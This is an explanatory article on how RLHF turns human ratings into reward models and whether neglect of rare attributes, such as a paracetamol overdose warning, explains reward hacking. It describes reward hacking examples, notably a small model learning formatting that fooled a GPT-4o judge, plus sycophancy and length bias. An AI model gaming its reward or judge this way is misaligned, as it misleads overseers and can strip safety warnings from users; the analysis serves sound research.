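# How human raters and reward models weigh the attributes of AI answers, and whether neglect of minor ones explains reward hacking

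## How ratings of AI answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. A rater, usually a paid contractor, reads two or more answers to the same question and marks which is better. Developers gather thousands of these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the chatbot to give answers that this model predicts raters will prefer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and writes that since late 2023 developers have needed some form of it to release a good model.

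An answer has many attributes, or properties that a rater could judge separately, such as accuracy, length, formatting and confidence of tone. The rater, however, records a single choice for the whole answer.

Suppose someone with a heavy cold and a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take. One answer, of about 250 words, says that paracetamol is an effective choice, gives the dose under a bold heading (one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart), and adds bulleted advice about fluids, rest and sleep. The other, of about 50 words, gives the same dose and warns that many cold and flu remedies already contain paracetamol, which counts towards the daily limit. The long answer contains nothing false, but the warning is probably the most useful sentence in either answer, because a person with a cold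 may well have such a remedy at home and too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

### From a verdict to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers. OpenAI used these to teach its language model GPT-3 to respond to requests instead of merely continuing a text. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking gives a winner and a loser for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

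On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer changed so that it reads a question and an answer and puts out one number, the score. Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer ought to have. The data contain only winners and losers, so developers need a rule that connects two scores to the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out, statisticians first developed for matches between players of games. A Stanford textbook derives the Elo ratings of chess players from the same formula. For the paracetamol pair it reads:

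$$P(\text{rater prefers long}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})}}$$

Here $r_{\text{long}}$ and $r_{\text{short}}$ are the two scores, and the logistic function on the right turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores better predict the raters' choices. Suppose the model initially scores the long answer 0.5 and the short one 1.0. The formula then gives the long answer a 38% chance of winning. If the rater picked the long answer, the training procedure computes a penalty of 0.97, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that penalty. Once the scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the chance is 62% and the penalty 0.47. The procedure repeats this over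 all the pairs. Because the same parameters produce every score, an adjustment for one pair also changes the scores of similar answers, so the long answer's win can raise the scores of other long, confident, neatly formatted answers on quite different subjects.

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes no probability. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. The gap reflects how often raters choose one answer over the other: if 73 raters in 100 chose the long paracetamol answer, a perfectly fitted reward model would score it one point higher than the other. Real reward models fit less closely. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. In a test of how well the method carries over to new people, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of raters whose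 choices they were trained on, and 70% for other raters.

### From a score to a policy

In the last stage, the chatbot, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

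An unchecked policy drifts towards strange text that happens to score well; Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without a brake language models often end up producing nonsense. The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy earns

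$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The policy pays a price for any answer that it has made much likelier than before.

Lambert derives the policy that does best under this rule. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes the two paracetamol answers equally often and the long one leads by a point, with 73 raters in 100 preferring it. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy writes the long answer 88% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.2, it does so more than 99% of the time, so users almost never see the answer with the warning, which 27 raters in 100 preferred.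 Actual training only approximates this optimum, but a small $\beta$ generally makes the model write the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

Developers have since changed almost every part of this method, and Lambert counts RLHF as one component of a longer process. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. AI judges, language models prompted to compare or grade answers, now supply many of the ratings. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result, so much of the training needs no human or AI judgement. No program can check whether a reply about paracetamol is reassuring enough or cautious enough, so training on such questions still relies heavily on a person's overall judgement or a model's imitation of it.

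### What a verdict leaves out

Suppose the rater picks the long paracetamol answer. The reward model receives a record of the question, the two answers and the choice. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) observe that the datasets available for analysis typically contain little else, and caution against treating a preference label as a direct measurement of quality.

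That record doesn't include the reason for the choice. It could have been the length, the bold heading, the reassuring tone, the extra advice about fluids, or a dislike of warnings. Suppose one reward model adds a point for every 200 words, another adds a point for a heading, and a third subtracts a point for any warning. Each scores the long answer one point higher, gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and incurs a penalty of 0.31, so training on this comparison can't favor one over another. Yet they would train very different chatbots, and the third would produce one that strips warnings out of medical advice.

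More verdicts help the reward model distinguish the effects of different attributes when those attributes don't always occur together. For example, comparing a long plain answer with a short formatted one separates length from formatting. The reward model can learn how much raters value a needed warning only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other lacks it, and such pairs may be scarce. If they make up 1% of 10,000 comparisons, there are 100 of them, and in many of those the answers will also differ in length and tone. Casper and colleagues add that several reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data.

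Some raters also mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of up to eight points, but as Lambert notes, developers usually discard this information by reducing the mark to a win or a loss before training. Casper and colleagues show the effect with an example. An evaluator always values type A actions at 1. The same evaluator values type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value and counts them as 0 in the other 60%. Type B averages 4 but loses most comparisons with type A. The paracetamol warning could easily be like type B, because raters would value it highly if they thought of cold remedies and otherwise give it no credit.

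Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, because the researchers really cared about those two qualities. An answer could therefore be preferred in training for a quality that ranked lower in the final evaluation.

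### Reward hacking

A reward model's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy but lowers what it stands for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A medical chatbot would be reward hacking in a similar way if its scores rose as its answers became longer and more confident, while fewer of them told people with colds to check the medicine packet.

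The blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on factual questions, with a larger model, GPT-4o, deciding which answers were right. Around step 400, the share of answers marked correct on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but the model had not become better at answering them. It had learned a style of headings, bullets and bold type that GPT-4o accepted, and only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. Training looked normal with three other models and with every other mix of rewards the researchers tried, so the episode shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

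Whether scores that rise without any improvement in the answers count as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term for cases in which the trained policy does worse at the true goal than the policy it started from, so a mere lack of improvement does not quite qualify. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for outputs that score highly but that people find undesirable. Its examples are sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), excessive length, and answers that convince people without being more accurate.

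### The hypothesis

One possible explanation for these failures starts from the rarity of attributes such as the paracetamol warning. It makes three claims:

1. Raters or reward models neglect attributes that seldom differ between the answers under comparison.
2. Optimising a policy against the resulting reward then damages those attributes.
3. This damage accounts for the reward hacking that researchers observe.

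Each claim could be true while the next is false, and each needs its own evidence.

An attribute that matters is neglected when it has too little influence on the reward, whether because raters miss it, because they notice it but give it too little weight, or because the reward model fails to learn it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that preference scores cover most kinds of error fairly well but under-represent factuality, which is close to neglect, and that an answer's assertiveness skews what raters perceive. Factual errors may be common, though, and the hypothesis is about attributes that rarely vary. Ouyang and colleagues had raters check models' answers for a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice, and all but four occurred too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models. This result doesn't show whether raters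 would overlook harmful advice if they came across it.

Neglect alone does not produce damage, because a policy whose reward ignores warnings could keep writing them at the old rate. Warnings are likely to disappear if they conflict with something the reward favors, as a warning might when it makes an answer sound less confident. Casper and colleagues describe how the loss could then reinforce itself, because features with underestimated rewards gradually disappear from the answers that developers collect for the next round of feedback. Once the policy has stopped warning people about cold remedies, raters no longer see pairs in which one answer has the warning, and the reward model gets no further chance to learn its value.

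Reward hacking can also have causes unrelated to rare attributes. GPT-4o's mistake in the Qwen run concerned whether an answer was right, which is a major attribute in a set of factual questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study of medical and scientific answers graded against written criteria (a rubric), distinguishes two problems: graders that give credit for criteria an answer has not met, and rubrics that favour answers which judges without a rubric rate as worse overall. A rubric that omits something important resembles neglect, but a grader's misreading of an answer does not. Reward models can also overvalue an attribute. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A reward model that overvalues confidence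 may be undervaluing warnings, or it may be making a separate mistake.

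## What it means to give an attribute weight, or to neglect it

A warning about cold remedies could decide nearly every comparison where only one answer includes it, yet explain very few of ten thousand verdicts because such comparisons are rare. Testing whether raters neglect the warning therefore requires measuring how strongly it affects their choices in those comparisons separately from how often the comparisons occur.

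### The verdict as a weighted sum

Replacing the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum over attributes shows what each attribute contributes:

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_1$ is how much more of the first attribute answer A has than answer B, and $w_1$ is the weight of that attribute. An attribute that both answers have equally has no effect, because its $d$ is zero. If the answers differ by one unit of a single attribute, a weight of 0.5 gives the answer with more of it a 62% chance of winning, and a weight of 1.5 gives it an 82% chance. A weight of zero leaves the chance at 50%, and −1.5 cuts it to 18%.

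*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, and the formula above is the same regression with named attributes in place of a learned score. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted it to 21 AI judges, using each judge's own comparisons of the answers on 87 attributes. This let them separate how a judge compares answers on an attribute from how much that attribute counts in its overall preference. They caution that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, and the same is true of weights for a person. The formula also assumes that an attribute is worth the same in every answer. This is false of warnings, which are useless in a reply about the history of aspirin, so the examples below use only questions that call for a warning.

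Psychologists have long estimated weights with a method called policy capturing. They give a person many cases whose attributes vary, record a judgement of each, and regress the judgements on the attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies this method to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in caution and caveat phrases was associated with a rating 0.05 points higher.

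Most studies report standardised effects like these because word counts and warnings have no common unit. A standardised effect is an attribute's weight multiplied by its standard deviation among the answers being compared. A value near zero for caveats can therefore mean that raters don't care about them or that the answers hardly differed in them. In the PRISM analysis it could also mean that the effects of useful and useless caveats cancelled out, because the measure counts cautious phrases whether or not the question called for caution.

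### A worked example

Suppose raters care about only two attributes, length and whether an answer includes a certain caveat. Length has a weight of 0.5, and the difference in length between two answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, say 100 words. The caveat has a weight of 1.5, so it is worth three units of length. But only 2% of pairs differ in the caveat, with answer A alone having it in 1% and answer B alone in the other 1%. The standard deviation of the difference in the caveat is therefore the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14.

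| | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of the variation the two explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 85% |
| Caveat | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 15% |

The last column gives the squares of the products, 0.25 and 0.045, which are the variances each attribute adds to the score gap. A study reporting standardised effects would correctly find length more than twice as influential as the caveat, and a study reporting weights would correctly find the caveat three times as influential as length.

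Suppose two reward models are trained on these verdicts. One has learned both weights exactly, and the other has learned the weight of length but nothing about the caveat. The first predicts 60.0% of the raters' choices and the second predicts 59.5%. Even the first can't do much better than 60%, because most pairs differ only modestly in length and the raters' choices between them are close to a coin toss.

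The two models make the same predictions on the 98% of pairs that don't differ in the caveat. On the other 2%, the model that uses the caveat is right 81% of the time and the other 56%, a gap of 25 points that lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. A model that used the caveat but not length would score 50.6%, a loss of more than nine points. A test set of 2,000 pairs measures a model's accuracy only to within about two points either way, so a developer who chose a reward model by its overall accuracy could easily pick the one without the caveat. If 20% of pairs differed in the caveat, leaving it out would lower accuracy by about five points, which would be hard to overlook.

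### What rarity does to an estimated weight

It is tempting to conclude that a regression will underestimate the weight of a rare attribute. Rarity alone doesn't have this effect. Among pairs of equal length that differ in the caveat, 82% of verdicts go to the answer that has it, whether such pairs make up half of the data or a fiftieth. A researcher with fewer of them sees the same proportion through more noise. The standard error of the caveat's weight is roughly

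$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n f p (1-p)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $f$ is the share that differ in the caveat, and $p$ is the chance that the answer with the caveat wins. With 10,000 pairs the standard error is about 0.18, so the estimate would usually fall between 1.1 and 1.9, while the estimate for length would fall between 0.46 and 0.54. With 1,000 pairs, only 20 of them informative about the caveat, the range widens to between 0.4 and 2.6. These errors run in both directions. In small samples logistic regression tends, if anything, to overstate weights slightly.

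An estimate that is too low on average needs a further cause, and regularisation is one. Statisticians often add a penalty on large weights so that a model doesn't fit noise. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out what two common penalties do to attributes that are either present or absent. For uncorrelated attributes in ordinary linear regression, leaving noise aside, the ridge penalty, which is proportional to the square of each weight, gives

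$$\hat{w} = w \cdot \frac{n v}{n v + \lambda}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the attribute (the spread squared) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With 10,000 pairs, $nv$ is 10,000 for length and 200 for the caveat. A penalty of 200 lowers the weight of length from 0.5 to 0.49 and halves the weight of the caveat, from 1.5 to 0.75. The lasso penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, subtracts $\lambda / nv$ and stops at zero. At a strength of 300 it takes length down to 0.47 and removes the caveat altogether.

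Larsson and Wallin found the same effect in simulations with noise. They gave 20 of 1,000 attributes a true weight of 1 and made some of the 20 much more lopsided than others. Without rescaling, the lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to an attribute that had the same value in 99% of cases. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation removes this bias under ridge, and dividing by its variance removes it under the lasso, but either correction makes the estimates for rare attributes noisier.

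A neural reward model has no single coefficient for caveats, so these formulas don't carry over directly. Developers do restrain such models, by penalising large parameters or stopping training early, and these restraints plausibly also reduce the influence of rare attributes more than that of common ones, though the simulations don't test this. In ridge regression, a million pairs would bring the caveat's weight back to 1.49 under the same penalty, so if the effect works the same way in neural models, more data of the same kind would remove it.

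Correlated attributes can also bias the estimate of a weight. Suppose raters dislike a hesitant tone, with a weight of −1, and answers with the caveat are 0.6 units more hesitant on average. A study that measures caveats but not tone would put the caveat's weight at about 0.9 instead of 1.5. If answers with the caveat instead tended to have something raters like, such as a reassuring opening, the estimate would be too high. Reward models have the same problem with attributes that merely accompany what raters want. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one that learned to exploit surface cues that predicted the winning answer in its training data.

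Labelling errors can also bias an attribute's weight relative to the others if they affect some attributes more than others. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, every weight shrinks by a similar proportion, so the caveat's weight relative to length stays about the same. If they fail to see the caveat, only its weight shrinks. A rater who overlooks the caveat in 60% of cases and otherwise gives it a weight of 1.5 will choose the answer that has it 63% of the time when nothing else differs. A regression on these choices would estimate a weight of 0.52, about a third of the weight the rater gives the caveat when they notice it.

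### Judging by visible cues

Whether a weight of 0.52 is too low depends on what it ought to be. The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied a way to ask this in his lens model, which Kenneth Hammond and others turned into a statistical method in the 1960s. The model concerns people who judge something they can't observe directly, such as whether a job candidate will succeed, from cues they can observe. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out as a pair of regressions on the same cues. One predicts the person's judgements and the other predicts the true outcome. The correlation between the judgements and the outcome, called achievement, then splits into parts:

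$$\text{achievement} = \text{matching} \times \text{predictability} \times \text{consistency} + \text{remainder}$$

Predictability measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and consistency measures how steadily the person applies their own weights. The matching index is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it is high when the person's weights are close to those that best predict the outcome. The remainder captures agreement that the regressions miss, for instance because the person uses a cue that the researcher left out. It equals the correlation between the errors of the two regressions, multiplied by the square roots of both regressions' unexplained shares of variance.

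For the paracetamol answers, the outcome might be a pharmacist's view of which answer is safer. A rater could match that view poorly because the text offers few clues to safety, because the rater judges inconsistently, or because the rater gives the warning too little weight. Only the third is neglect, and researchers can use the lens model to tell it apart from the other two.

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers (the journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249). Mean achievement was 0.55 and mean matching 0.81. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. AI answers differ in dozens of ways, so this finding suggests that raters' weights will fit poorly, though the studies didn't involve AI answers and their results varied widely. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and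 Decision-Making* argues that earlier syntheses failed to correct for measurement error and for reducing graded judgements to two categories, which may have distorted their comparisons between kinds of study.

Karelaia and Hogarth also compared people's judgements with the predictions of regressions fitted to those judgements. On average the regressions did better, correlating 0.64 with the outcome against 0.55 for the people, because a regression applies the same weights every time. A reward model replaces its raters in much the same way. It can smooth out their inconsistencies, but it keeps their weights, including any that are too small.

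However, the matching index can miss the neglect of a rare cue, because it counts each cue by its spread as well as its weight, as a standardised effect does. If the weights in the table above are right, and a judge gives length its proper weight but the caveat none, the judge's predictions still correlate with the right predictions at 0.92, well above the average in the studies. Finding such neglect would require comparing the weights one at a time.

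*Represented but misread* (2026) examines how language models weigh individual cues when judging whether reviews are truthful. After post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a language model to follow instructions, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.03). They made no use of first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33. The models neglected an informative cue, so neglect doesn't require low variance.

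### Weights that depend on the options

So far each attribute has had one fixed weight, but economists have found that people's weights shift with the range of values among the options. Two theories predict opposite shifts. Under relative thinking, a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range, so an attribute with a wide range loses weight. Under focusing, people attend to the attributes on which the options differ most, so an attribute with a wide range gains weight.

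Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the two against each other by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the price range led people to buy more, as relative thinking predicts. Adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17%.

Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, suspected that the effect of an attribute's range on its weight depends on how complicated the choice is. They asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts were fixed, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two varied, so that some participants saw a wide range of pay, from 0.10 to 4.80, and others saw a wide range in the number of tasks, from 1 to 20. When contracts consisted only of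 pay and one kind of task, the ranges made no detectable difference to how people ranked the two fixed contracts. When the contracts included two more kinds of task, people gave much more weight to the attribute with the wide range. The same happened with the simple contracts under time pressure.

Rating AI answers is closer to the complicated choice, since answers have many attributes and paid raters often work quickly. If focusing carries over, length would gain weight because answers differ so much in it. But these theories concern the range among the options at hand, while the hypothesis about rare attributes concerns the spread across a whole dataset. A rater comparing two answers, only one of which has the warning, sees the full range of that attribute, however rarely such a pair comes up, so focusing could increase the warning's weight. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer likewise propose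 in *Salience and Consumer Choice* that people put disproportionate weight on whatever stands out from the average of the choice set, as a warning in only one of several answers might.

Range effects could still lead raters to give rare attributes less weight if they judge each pair against the usual range from earlier comparisons, or if a wide gap in length within the same pair draws their attention away from the warning. These experiments used goods and work contracts, and they give no firm reason to expect either outcome when people rate AI answers.

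### Differences that raters miss

Range effects assume that people see the difference and then weigh it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models what happens when they may not see it. He replaces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$b + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap the rater would perceive after careful thought, $a$ is the attention that the comparison receives, and $b$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the familiar format. If $a$ is near zero and there is no default, raters split evenly however large $\Delta$ is. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and the verdicts look the same in both cases. A gap of 1.5 with attention of 0.35 gives the same verdicts as a gap of 0.52 with full attention.

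Xing proves that no method can in general separate reward, attention and default using verdicts alone, however much data there is. More labels help only when something else fixes the amount of attention. Even then, the number needed to tell which answer is better rises with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples it.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, because C's flaw is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures ranks B first, because it gives each answer a single score and B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

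Verdicts with this structure contain cycles that no single score per item can reproduce. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in win rates, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. This result is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't establish it, because, as Xing acknowledges, the pattern could also come from pooling different people and prompts.

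A separate dataset, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, gives a more direct view because the experimenters knew the true difference. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. Xing suggests that rating platforms could release the response times they already record. Judging medical advice is much harder than judging angles, so it is unknown how much response times would help there.

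Economists have also modelled attention to each attribute separately. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) compares two rules for a person who notices one attribute with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9. Option X is best on the first attribute and option Y on the second. Under a rule that multiplies attention across attributes and credits an option only where it ranks first, the person chooses Y six times as often as X. Under a rule that averages attention and credits an option for its full rank, the person chooses the two almost equally often (32.5% for Y and 30% for X). So even if we know that raters notice a warning 60% of the time, we can't tell how much it influences them without also knowing how they combine the attributes they notice.

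Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that a researcher can recover both attention and preferences from choices made on one attribute at a time. Ordinary preference data contain no such choices, because a rater gives one verdict on the whole answer.

### Four forms of neglect, and a weight of the wrong sign

An attribute's influence can get lost at four points between the answers and the reward model. It can also reach the reward model but in the wrong direction, a different problem with similar effects. The paracetamol warning shows how to tell these cases apart.

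The attribute may not vary in the data. If every answer that raters see includes the warning, or every answer omits it, their verdicts give no information about its value, even if every rater would choose the safer answer. We can check this by counting the pairs in which only one answer has the warning. Having more raters judge the same pairs would not help, but writing a version of an answer with the warning added would. The two cases also differ for users, who start out getting the warning only if the chatbot's answers all include it.

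Raters may miss a real difference between the answers. A rater might skim the short answer and miss the warning in its last sentence, or read it without knowing that taking two medicines with the same ingredient is dangerous. Researchers could detect this by asking raters which answer better protects someone who is also taking a cold remedy, or by pointing out the warning and asking them to choose again. If far more raters then choose the short answer, their first choices reflected missing attention or knowledge rather than a settled preference.

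A rater may also notice the difference and give it little weight. This rater has read and understood the warning but still prefers the long answer for its advice on fluids and sleep, even when someone points the warning out. Whether this is neglect depends on a standard outside the verdicts. The rater gives the warning too little weight if the standard is preventing overdoses, but makes no mistake if the standard is the rater's own preference. For attributes such as humour or formality, there may be no outside standard, and a low weight is then a matter of taste.

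In the fourth form of neglect, the reward model fails to learn a preference that raters have. Raters see the warning and choose the answer that has it 82% of the time, but the reward model gives it little or no credit, either because few pairs differ in it or because something limits how much the model learns from them. To check for this, a developer can add the warning to an answer, or delete it, and compare the change in score with raters' choices between the same two versions. Under the weights in the worked example, the score should change by 1.5 points. Overall accuracy is a poor test because a model that had learned nothing about the warning would lose only half a percentage point.

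These losses compound. If raters overlook the warning in 60% of cases, its apparent weight falls from 1.5 to 0.52. If regularisation then halves that, the reward model ends up with a weight of 0.26 and predicts that raters will choose the answer with the warning 56% of the time, whereas attentive raters would choose it 82% of the time. A researcher who examined only the reward model couldn't tell how much each cause had lowered the weight.

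A weight of the wrong sign looks like neglect because both make warnings rare, but a wrongly signed attribute still has plenty of influence on the score. Some raters may find the warning patronising, or the reward model may have linked warnings with evasive answers. Chen and colleagues found that refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points per standard deviation, so a useful warning that reads like a disclaimer could lower an answer's score. Deleting the warning and scoring the answer again distinguishes the two cases, because the score hardly changes under neglect but rises under a wrong sign.

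The wrong sign can also come from chance when pairs are few. If raters gave the caveat a true weight of 0.5, a dataset of 1,000 pairs with only 20 informative ones would produce a negative estimate about one time in seven. An average weight near zero can hide strong, opposite weights among raters. If half the raters give the warning a weight of 1.5 and the other half −1.5, the group splits evenly, as it would if nobody had noticed the warning.

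## Which attributes human raters reward

To estimate weights from real ratings, researchers must first decide which attributes to measure. If they write the list in advance, they may miss something raters respond to. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had an algorithm propose the attributes and applied it to seven preference datasets. Chen and colleagues wrote their own list of twelve text features for the PRISM answers, which let them compare people's ratings with what the same people had said they wanted. Both studies reveal little about how raters weigh accuracy, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and Chen and colleagues had no record of whether an answer was true.

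### Letting the data propose the attributes

Movva and colleagues first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's shows how the two differ, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using about four per pair. With so few features, each tends to capture one recurring contrast, such as one answer using lists where the other uses paragraphs.

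GPT-5 then described the contrast between the answers in five pairs where a feature was strong. A smaller model read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the description better. Movva and colleagues kept the description only if these marks correlated with the feature, and on average about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how well each feature predicts the raters' choices, holding the difference in word count constant.

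This procedure separates measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired answers differ, so the ratings could reveal what people think of it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts their choices. A developer can check which preferences a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate the answers.

The attributes raters can choose between depend on where the answers come from. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. The answers in PRISM came from many models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ in substance, for example in whether they stress social justice or practical steps.

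Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over five datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the share ranged from 93% for Chatbot Arena to 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the remainder is information that embeddings of the answers capture badly, such as whether an answer is correct for the question asked.

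Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing, which the method did not use. In 60% of 5,000 cases, an AI judge matched the rater's explanation to at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. People don't always know why they chose an answer, so these matches support the features but don't prove that the features drove the choices.

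The method probably works less well for rare attributes. An autoencoder with 32 features reduces its error most by covering common contrasts, so an attribute that differs in only 2% of pairs is less likely to get its own feature. Using 128 features yielded 72 distinct ones for Community Alignment instead of 24, but across the datasets, using more features did not improve prediction of raters' choices. The extra features could be unimportant, or they could be important but rare, since an attribute that decides only a few comparisons barely changes overall accuracy.

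### What the datasets reward

Movva and colleagues measure a feature's effect as the difference between an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and its chance when it has less, with length held equal. An effect of +19 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time, and −31 points means that it wins about 35%. Because the calculation leaves out pairs that don't differ on the feature, the effect is closer to a weight than to a standardised effect. The table gives examples from the five datasets they analyse most closely, including the full lists that Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) printed in the first version of the paper.

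| Dataset | What the answer does | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
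| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informs in several sentences instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |

Raters in most of the datasets favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences varied by dataset. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had an AI judge mark the same set of attributes in 10,000 pairs from each of the five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any attribute tested. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, so opposing preferences may cancel or combine in ways nobody planned.

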